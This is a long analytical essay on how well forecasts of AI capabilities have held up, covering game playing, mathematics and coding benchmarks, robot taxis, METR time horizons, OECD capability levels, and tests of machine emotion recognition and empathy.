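The best-documented predictions of when machines would acquire something like intuition are about Go. The game has far too many continuations for anyone to calculate, so strong players rely on a sense of which moves look right, and many people thought machines would need a very long time to acquire it. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed it would take about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

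AlphaGo's neural network learned to pick out promising moves by training on expert games and then on games against itself, and the program examined only those moves in depth. Hut had expected a barrier, but learning from examples removed it. Even Coulom, who knew the programs well, guessed a date eight years too late. Neither man gave probabilities, so nobody can score their guesses properly.

The milestone in the 2016 survey was harder, because it allowed the machine only about 50,000 practice games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game without any human examples and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It needed 4.9 million practice games, far fewer than the original AlphaGo but about a hundred times the survey's limit. Alexander counted the milestone as unmet in 2023, and no well-known program seems to have met it since. But labs have had little reason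 to try, so this is weak evidence that they couldn't.

Whether the forecast has failed depends on the version. Researchers who named years gave a median of mid-2024, which has passed. Combining their answers with those of respondents who gave probabilities moves the date to 2034. The milestone also limits only the number of games, so a program could spend months of computing time studying each one, which no human player can do. If a machine eventually passes, it may do so by extracting more from each game through sheer calculation, which would be weak evidence that it had learned as people do.

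### Too late on mathematics and coding

The clearest forecasting errors since 2021 have been on tests that software can mark. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest in which participants expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model scored about 50% that month. Forecasters underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it by even more.

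The biggest known miss on the 2016 list is also in mathematics. Researchers who named years gave 2051 as the date when a machine could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, when the best human entrant scored 90. DeepSeek ran the test itself. It also used a lot of computing on each problem, but the survey's definition of feasibility ignores running costs. The much-criticised 2022 group had said 2027, which was closer.

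The same thing happened with harder problems. FrontierMath is a set of problems that can take expert mathematicians days. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was out of date by the end of 2024, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24%.

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the 2030 figure about five years early.

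A reader of the Institute's article pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so comparing percentages overstates what the new model added. On a test this small, each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, and the expert forecast of 14% means about two correct answers. The result is still evidence that the experts underestimated progress, but it is much weaker evidence than a similar jump on a test with hundreds of problems. The Institute's finding that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH and two other tests matters more.

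The panel's next near-term forecast looked low within weeks. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what AI models' longest time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert forecast as 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was only 18 minutes below the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

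There is little good evidence that people who expect human-level AI soon should now get more credit. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents who expected it by 2030 scored about the same on their 2025 forecasts as those who expected it later, and the later group did very slightly better. Two people can predict the same test scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

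### Too early on cars and robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, says they have held up well, though he was "a little too optimistic" overall. He also tracks twenty predictions that industry executives were making about self-driving cars in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true.

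By his strict standard, a car is driverless only if nobody helps it remotely, and Waymo's robot taxis can call on remote staff. This reliance mattered in December 2025, when the power failed across much of San Francisco and Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Many asked a human to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. On an ordinary day, however, a passenger would see a taxi with no driver in it.

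One of Brooks's own dates also holds up only under the strict definition, and is far too pessimistic under a looser one. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one eight years before that, but he doesn't count it because it uses remote staff and its cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will.

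Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they count as correct even if the event happens long afterwards or never. He also gives no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score. His record is therefore good evidence that the executives were too hopeful, but weaker evidence that his own dates were accurate.

By mid-2026, Brooks had ruled out some capabilities arriving before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote off robot taxis in fifty of the biggest American cities by then, this time allowing remote help. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027. He also ruled out robots that help old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. He had seen no reliable demonstration of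 even one of the care tasks. In 2018 he had thought a laboratory might demonstrate the delivery robot as early as 2025.

The executives had cars to sell, and they were predicting services on public roads, which depend on regulators and costs as well as on ability. The experts who underestimated test scores were predicting only what a model could do in a test. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that forecasters underestimate software and overestimate machines that move.

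The 2016 survey allows a fairer comparison, because the same group dated both kinds of task under the same definition of feasibility. Levermore found that text and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. The median date for folding laundry passed in 2021 or 2022, and the task had still not been achieved. But three of the other overdue tasks were StarCraft, Angry Birds and a set of old Atari games, which don't require a body. Levermore thought AI had not beaten the best Angry Birds players mainly because no lab had seriously tried. He guessed that if the top labs had spent a year on Angry Birds, Atari, laundry and the strict version of Go, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of managing two of the four.

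## How uneven are current systems, and how fast do the gaps close?

By September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra could work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need. Other abilities have lagged. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), AI could complete programming tasks about fifty times longer than the tasks it could complete by operating a computer as people do. The length of the tasks it could complete was doubling every few months in both areas. If both lengths double every four months, computer use takes about 23 months to reach programming's starting level. Programming also improves fiftyfold in that time, so it is still about fifty times ahead.

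### Seeing, and acting on what is seen

According to OODA Loop's summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, several leading models match or beat people on tests of multimodal reasoning, where questions combine text with images or other material. Even an older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and still managed 67.4% for videos lasting between half an hour and an hour.

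Acting on what is on a screen has been harder. OSWorld tests this with simple computer tasks in which the system sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard. In Epoch AI's comparison, people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, and the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. That AI score dates from 2025 and is too old to describe current models. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's best computer use model", but this is the company's ranking of its own product and doesn't measure how close Astra comes to human performance.

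OSWorld examined 550 early failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the system had planned the right steps. These errors may reflect poor vision, but that can't be the whole explanation, because METR found AI about as far behind on WebArena as on OSWorld. WebArena is a similar test in which systems can read a web page's underlying structure as text.

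Some of the clearest evidence of a gap in perception concerns intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects behave. IntPhys 2, released by Meta researchers in 2025, is a set of computer-generated videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing or passing through a solid barrier. People could almost always tell which was which, but most of the models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do much better. Still, the result shows that AI could answer difficult questions about pictures before it had a small child's sense of what objects can do.

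### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, which designs tests of general intelligence. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, and the score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people took.

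ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replace the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. The headline scores also come from different effort settings. The difference between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 points when both use high effort.

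OpenAI had already found this effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra suggest the same effect.

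The Standard score is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, still a very large improvement. For dating feasibility, though, 99.9% seems the better figure, because a lab could build memory into its system, and the people who took the test could also remember their earlier thoughts.

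ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Even Astra's lower score is above that, although it comes from a different set of games. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

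This is close to a milestone from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, playing a random computer game at a novice's level after ten minutes' practice, but doesn't quite meet it. The ARC games share one format, their rules never vary by chance, and the model receives each frame as text, so it doesn't have to see anything. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is human-level AI.

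The result also isn't good evidence of intuition, because Astra wrote down rules, coordinates and plans in a compact notation that it invented as it went along. But Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, which suggests that it can play well without much deliberation. It isn't clear how much working it still did in its visible text at that setting.

### The OECD's levels

These tests use different scales, so comparing an OSWorld score with an ARC score doesn't show which ability is ahead. The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 partly to describe progress in terms non-specialists can follow. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the levels AI had reached by November 2024, on scales from 1 to 5.

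| Ability | Level | What the next level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Interpreting context well, handling every form of input, learning continuously |
| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and appearance, improving through feedback |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from interaction with the world |
| Social interaction | 2 | Reading body language and inferring people's intentions |

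A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. They rate AI at the highest level at which some system consistently and reliably shows most of the aspects described. The word "most" leaves room for judgement. The experts put language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn as they went, but rounded up to level 3 because the models met most of the other requirements.

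The evidence behind the levels varies a good deal. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half of the sample performed at level 2, three applications reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The experts also rated 32 component skills, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and the opinions of ChatGPT. Both exercises pointed to level 3. For social interaction, the experts had few tests, so they compared well-known systems with the level descriptions. They placed GPT-4o and Aibo, Sony's robot dog, at level 2, although the two systems had nearly opposite weaknesses. GPT-4o had a good social memory but no body, while Aibo had a body but was much worse at solving social problems.

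Language and vision are both at level 3, but they may not be equally close to human ability, because the experts built each scale separately. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, which the OECD says is why all nine abilities ended up at level 2 or 3. Hearing has no scale, and speech counts as one aspect of language.

OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes a September 2022 exercise, held before the OECD built its own scales, in which experts used McKinsey's eighteen capabilities to judge AI on work tasks such as giving a manicure. They found the categories unclear and the human-level standard ambiguous. Two months earlier, twelve experts had rated their confidence that AI could do each of thirteen tasks. One expert's confidence averaged 30% and another's 73%. If specialists judging the same tasks can differ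 that much about current AI, a single published level must leave out plenty of disagreement.

The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. In a call for evidence early that year, it named keeping the indicators up to date as a priority. In June its project page showed its mapping of the capabilities to occupations but no new levels, so the published levels describe systems almost two years old. The learning level is an obvious one to reassess, since level 4 involves exploring an environment and learning from it, as Astra does in the ARC games. But level 4 also covers unknown and changing environments, such as other people's homes, and success at tidy puzzles doesn't show that a system can learn in those.

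The levels come without dates, and the steps between them needn't be equally large, so they give a forecaster no trend to extend.

### Comparing abilities by the length of the task

METR's time horizon has a trend, and the 2025 comparison extended the measure beyond software. The researchers ran almost no new experiments and instead used nine existing tests that had public scores for many models and tasks whose completion time for a person they could estimate.

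Some of the human times are rough. The times for METR's own software tasks mostly come from timing skilled people. But for a set of competition mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 and got 24 right. For one set of programming problems, he relied on his memory of how long similar ones took him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR also divided some times by the human success rate to allow for human failure, so a 112-second OSWorld task counts as about 155 seconds.

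METR then assumed that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person t minutes and the model's 50% time horizon is h minutes, the chance of success is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

where c is the chance of guessing the right answer and β measures how quickly longer tasks become harder for the model. When guessing is impossible and t equals h, P is 50%, as it should be. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed on about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 65% of 50-minute ones.

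When scores were broken down by task or difficulty, METR estimated both h and β. When only an overall percentage was available, it assumed β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that percentage. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave an answer within 25% of the full method's. The shortcut is riskier on other tests, because β may be quite different there.

In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were between 50 and more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving improved much more slowly, with Tesla's system taking about 20 months to double its horizon, measured by how far it went before a driver took over. The Tesla figures came from a website that collects reports from owners. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, so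 the figures describe Tesla's progress rather than the limits of machine driving.

Video understanding didn't fit METR's time-horizon method. Gemini's scores fell so slowly as videos got longer that, extrapolating the trend, its accuracy would drop to half only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long. To check whether the extra footage was simply irrelevant to the questions, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a test that records how much of each video matters to the answer. The length of the relevant part also made little or no difference. METR therefore gave no time horizon for video, so this important part of perception has test scores but no time-horizon trend.

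### How long does catching up take?

Suppose that one ability trails another by a factor of G, and that its horizon doubles every d months. It reaches the leader's present level after

T = d × log₂ G

months. For a factor of 50, log₂ G is about 5.64, so the ability has to double 5.64 times. In the table below, the leader doubles every four months throughout.

| Trailing ability doubles every | Time to reach the leader's present level | Leader's advantage by then |
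|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11 months | 7 times |
| 4 months | 23 months | 50 times |
| 6 months | 34 months | about 350 times |
| 8 months | 45 months | 2,500 times |

The 23-month gap is consistent with METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. If the 23 months are counted from March 2025, the date of that comparison, computer use would reach the leading fields' 100-minute horizon in early 2027. If METR's range of two to six months for the doubling time in those fields also held for computer use, the date could fall anywhere from early 2026 to early 2028.

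The size of the gap affects the closing date less than the doubling time does. METR puts the gap at about 50 times in one place and about 100 times in another, but a gap twice as large takes only one more doubling to close. At four months per doubling, that moves the date from early 2027 to the middle of that year. For the 50-fold gap, increasing the doubling time from four months to six delays the date by eleven months.

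A lagging capability can reach the leader's present level and still be behind, because the leader keeps improving. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays 50-fold. If the horizon for computer use doubled every three months and the one for software every four, they would draw level after 68 months, or nearly six years. Whether the gap matters depends on the job. A company that wants a machine to handle an hour of routine office work on screen only needs its horizon for that work to pass an hour, with enough reliability, even if the machine is still better at programming.

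### What the dates take for granted

The reliability of an extrapolated date is limited by how well the test matches the ability. METR expects test tasks to be easier than real ones in the same field, since they are nearly always cheap to run and mark, which also makes them easy to train on. On SWE-Lancer, a test made from paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it, so even natural-seeming measures of difficulty can fail. METR also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these tests barely measure.

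The trend also has to last. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but OSWorld was the only short-horizon test it felt it could rely on here, so it couldn't say whether abilities that start behind tend to catch up or stagnate. Test designers may also prefer fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster overall than it is. Growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential in its early stages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects a levelling-off curve because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. That is a fair reason not to predict a slowdown yet, but it doesn't rule one out.

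The choice of threshold can matter more than either of these. A 50% success rate is convenient to measure but too low for many purposes. If β is 0.6, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. At 99% they are about 200 times shorter, so a 100-minute horizon becomes 30 seconds. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would take nine months to reach the present 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would take about 31 months. Requiring 99% reliability would therefore delay the date by more than the fiftyfold gap between software and computer use does. The 99% figure is rough, because it relies on the far end of the curve, which METR hasn't tested. Measuring it properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

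A model can be much more reliable on some tasks at its 50% horizon than on others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer whose work resembled the first group could have used it straight away, while others might have had to wait for a much later model.

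METR's human times also assume somebody new to the job. A two-hour task is one that a recent hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced colleague may get much more done in that time. The tasks are also well specified, and METR found that AI did worse on messier work and when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

When METR added Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In early September its page still listed no newer model. The fiftyfold gap of March 2025 therefore can't simply be applied to today's systems, because its upper end is now beyond the range METR's tasks can reliably measure.

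Similarly, OSWorld would have become too easy to measure further progress. On METR's curve, a system with a 100-minute horizon should complete about 96% of tasks that count as 155 seconds long, so further improvement would barely raise its score. Forecasters would need longer screen tasks, with human times for each, to track computer use beyond that point. Longer tasks might not help with social abilities. Comforting someone for an hour isn't obviously twice as hard as comforting them for half an hour, and if length doesn't predict difficulty, there is no time horizon to extrapolate.

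## Has machine understanding of emotion arrived?

Machines already outscore most people on written tests of emotional intelligence, and strangers rate their kind replies at least as highly as human ones. Whether this counts as understanding emotion depends on whether the phrase means sensing what someone feels, reasoning about the feeling, responding well to it, or having emotions oneself. In 2023 McKinsey expected machines to match the median person at the first three between about 2030 and 2033. Researchers can test for those three abilities and so try to date their arrival, but the tests can't show whether a machine has emotions.

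### Reading faces and voices

Developers who want software to recognise emotion usually collect photographs, recordings or videos of people and ask raters to label each one with a word such as "anger" or "surprise". They train the software to match these labels, then test it on new examples. A score of 80% means that its answers matched the raters' labels for 80% of those examples. It doesn't show how often the software correctly identified what the people felt, because the raters were also guessing.

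*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A scowl is a dependable sign of anger only if people scowl most of the time when they are angry and rarely at other times, but angry people often don't scowl. The paper cites an analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in only about 22% of emotional episodes. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry.

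Most studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry, but this matters just as much. Suppose that someone is angry in 5% of the moments a camera records, and scowls in 25% of those moments. Suppose they also scowl in 5% of the other moments, perhaps because they are concentrating. The chance that a given scowl means anger is then

(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.21.

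Software that detected scowls perfectly and treated each one as anger would still be wrong four times out of five, and would miss three-quarters of angry moments. This is worrying because organisations are using or testing such software for surveillance, hiring and clinical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*.

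Raters may agree mainly because they have only a few words to choose from. Given a list of six emotions, they reliably call a scowling face angry. When researchers offer other options, people also call it "determined" or "puzzled". Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers associate with fear. Software that learns from a short list of labels could therefore be learning a convention that the raters share.

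Some later evidence is more favourable to face reading. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) examined how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. Viewers' expressions very accurately predicted the average feeling each video produced, and facial movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures. But individuals varied a great deal, so although a film studio could use this method to find out how an audience feels, a teacher couldn't rely on it to tell whether one pupil is upset.

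The viewers also reported at least 21 distinct kinds of emotion, far more than the usual six. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) likewise proposes a much larger map of emotion. A longer list of labels would help only up to a point, because *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* names several emotions, including jealousy, envy and regret, that seem to have no distinctive facial expression. People may need to know the situation to recognise them.

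Barrett's objection applies to people as well as machines. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors responded to detailed scenarios, and only fear, happiness and surprise produced moderately reliable faces. Other people judged photographs of the actors differently once they knew the scenario. If the median person is also poor at reading an isolated face, a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them. The objection therefore shows that agreement with labels is weak evidence either way, not that machines are worse than people at sensing emotion. A better test would have both humans and machines watch videos of people who had said what they were feeling, and guess the feeling. This test would still be imperfect because people sometimes misjudge their own feelings.

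### Models that watch and listen

Newer systems combine video, sound and a transcript, and some describe the emotion in their own words instead of choosing from a list. For this open-ended task, *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025) reports scores of 55.6% from video, 54.8% from text and 47.2% from audio. The scores came from fairly small models that anyone can download, such as Gemma2-9B for text and Qwen2-Audio-7B for sound, so the leading commercial systems may do much better. The percentages measure agreement with human descriptions and don't show how the models compare with a typical person.

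Models did nearly as well with text as with video, which suggests that much of what these tests measure as sensing is language understanding. Sound was the weakest source, although people often rely on tone of voice to tell whether someone who says "fine" means it.

More training may not solve the problem with labels. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026) compares its method with R1-Omni, a system trained to recognise emotion from video and sound using rewards that software can verify. Those rewards presumably depend on the labels, since software has no other way to check an emotion. A system trained this way could learn to match the raters' labels very closely, including their mistakes.

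Test designers have started to assess a model's reasoning as well as the emotion it names. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) lists older datasets, such as IEMOCAP and MELD, as used to score recognition alone. *MME-Emotion* (2025), which has eight kinds of task, also scores the reasoning behind an answer. This should make it easier to spot a model that gives the expected word for a bad reason, though a judge still has to decide what a good reason is.

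### Reasoning about feelings on paper

Researchers can test emotional reasoning without a camera by describing a situation in writing. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 flash, Microsoft's Copilot 365, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025.

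In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor is leaving, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes when a colleague starts crying while talking about his dismissal. The five possible responses range from cancelling the meeting to putting off the conversation until another day.

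| Test | What it asks | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Which action would help someone in a distressing situation | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Which emotion a situation would cause, or what caused an emotion | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone felt in a longer story | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | What to think when you are upset at work | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | How to respond to someone else's emotion at work | 45% | 75% |

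Schlegel and colleagues report an average score of 56% for humans and 81% for the six models overall. McKinsey also used the top quartile of people as a threshold, and the models seem to have passed that too. If human scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter starts about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average. On GEMOK-Blends, where the human average was 67% and the standard deviation 18 points, that is about 79%. The models averaged 85% on that test, and they exceeded the corresponding thresholds on the other four tests by more.

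The human scores came from the studies that originally validated the tests. Most of the participants were students, so the scores may not be a good guide to the median worker. In a later part of the project, 467 British and American adults averaged 62% on the original tests, two of which were shortened. This narrows the gap from 25 points to about 19.

The models could have seen some of the questions in training, because all the STEM and STEU questions are available online. But they did better on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result, although copyrighted questions can still end up in a training set. ChatGPT-4 could also write new tests. People got 63% of its questions right, compared with 62% of the originals, and raters found that 88% of the new scenarios had no close match among the original ones. But the new tests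 varied in quality, and the STEM version was far too easy, with people getting 93% of the questions right.

A more basic limitation is that experts and psychological theories determine the "correct" answers. The models' high scores therefore show that they answer as a psychologist would, or at least a Western one, since the tests were developed by psychologists in Australia and Switzerland. The best response to the crying colleague depends on who he is. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous, and that a good listener has to remember what someone said earlier.

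### When the wording changes

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, has a longer history of tests. One is the story in which a toy elephant is moved to another box while someone is out of the room. Schlegel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Tomer Ullman reported that trivial changes to such stories made language models fail. If the boxes were made of glass, for example, the returning person could see the elephant, but a model that had learned only the usual pattern would still say that the person will look in the wrong box.

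Newer models may cope better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models' answers are more robust when they reason first. But wording still affects some current models on other subjects. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that randomly changing the wording of general-knowledge, science and arithmetic questions lowered the accuracy of all seven models tested. The relative drop was about 7% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for a Gemini model and 36% for Gemma-2-2B, a very small model.

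Emotional intelligence scores might not fall by the same amounts, but the figures give a sense of scale. A 7% drop would lower a score of 81% to 75%, still well above the human averages. A 22% drop would lower it to 63%, about level with the newer human sample. Whether the models have passed the median person could therefore depend on how they handle rewording. To find out, researchers would have to test both people and models on the reworded questions, since unfamiliar phrasing may confuse people too.

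In most of these tests, the model only reads about other people and answers questions, but social life usually also requires acting. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a multi-step persuasion task, and *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can change what someone believes by planning and acting, not only by talking. These tasks are closer to the work of a salesperson, who has to guess what a customer believes and then decide what to do about it, but they are still some way from comforting someone.

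### Writing a reply that comforts someone

Researchers usually test an AI's emotional output by asking people to rate its replies. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) found that outside observers preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders. But observers aren't the people who need comfort, and they may be judging how well a reply is written.

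In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied how people judge empathic replies addressed to them. In three of the four experiments, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he has just died. They then chose a reply from a human or from AI, read it and rated it. In the fourth experiment, participants described situations from their own lives and received replies written for them. ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies in every experiment except the third, which reused human and AI replies from the study by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. Participants always knew whether a human or AI had written a reply.

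| Situations | Human writers | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, all negative | Student research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| Imagined, all negative | Student research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| Imagined, half positive | Crisis responders and highly rated amateurs | 62% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own | Strangers recruited online | 58% | 0.26 |

The leads are in points on a seven-point scale, for overall quality in the first experiment and empathy in the others. People tended to choose humans, but rated AI replies higher in all four experiments. They also thought the AI had put in more effort.

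The AI was clearly ahead of ordinary students but only just ahead of the selected human writers, who had training or an evident gift for kindness. Some of that difference may be due to the happier situations or the different set of AI replies, but it suggests that the choice of human comparison matters a lot. Wenger and colleagues also found no robust AI advantage over good human writers in how authentic the replies felt or how connected participants felt to the writer.

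Participants rated only the kind of reply they had chosen, which is a weakness in the design. Someone might pick AI mainly for problems they expect it to handle well, which would raise its ratings. Experiments that assign replies at random avoid this problem, and they also show that labels affect ratings. Wenger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues in which AI wrote every reply, but participants rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. Participants who suspected that AI had helped edit these supposedly human replies rated them lower.

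Ovsyannikova and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which AI replies generally did better than human ones, but people felt equally heard by both when each reply carried its true label. In Wenger's experiments, the AI stayed ahead even with true labels. The participants' freedom to choose and differences between the AI models may each explain some of this discrepancy.

Disclosure therefore seems to reduce the AI's advantage, but the AI still does at least as well as the ordinary human writers in these studies. Machines have probably reached the human median at writing a single reply to a stranger. Evidence for this was building before McKinsey's dates could be tested. In a 2023 study, medical professionals who didn't know the source preferred AI answers to doctors' answers in 78.6% of 585 cases, and rated them more empathetic. These ratings don't show whether the person receiving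 the reply was any better off a week later.

### Having an emotion

A machine could do all of this without feeling anything. Wenger and colleagues assume that AI has no emotional experience. Schlegel and colleagues say their results don't address whether AI can simulate feeling *with* someone. Neither team tested whether AI has emotions, and a higher score on their tests would not have shown whether it does.

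The tests record only answers, and a model that has learned from millions of descriptions of grief should give good answers about grief whether or not it can grieve, so a high score isn't evidence of feeling. Nor does a low score show that feeling is absent, because people with alexithymia have emotions but can't put them into words, and some would presumably do badly on a written test. Asking the model directly doesn't help much, because a model trained on human writing can produce a convincing report of sadness for the same reason it can produce a convincing condolence letter.

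Psychologists face a version of this problem with people. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of someone's emotional state depends to some extent on human judgement. Our judgements about other people have some support because their bodies and brains are similar to ours, but we can't draw the same conclusion about a language model on that basis.

A forecaster could get around this by defining fear as, for example, any internal state that makes a model avoid threats. This would make the milestone testable, but the date would depend on the definition. Someone who thinks that fear must be felt could accept the test result and still deny that the machine was afraid. The two sides would need to agree on what produces feelings and how to detect them before they could date the arrival of felt emotion.

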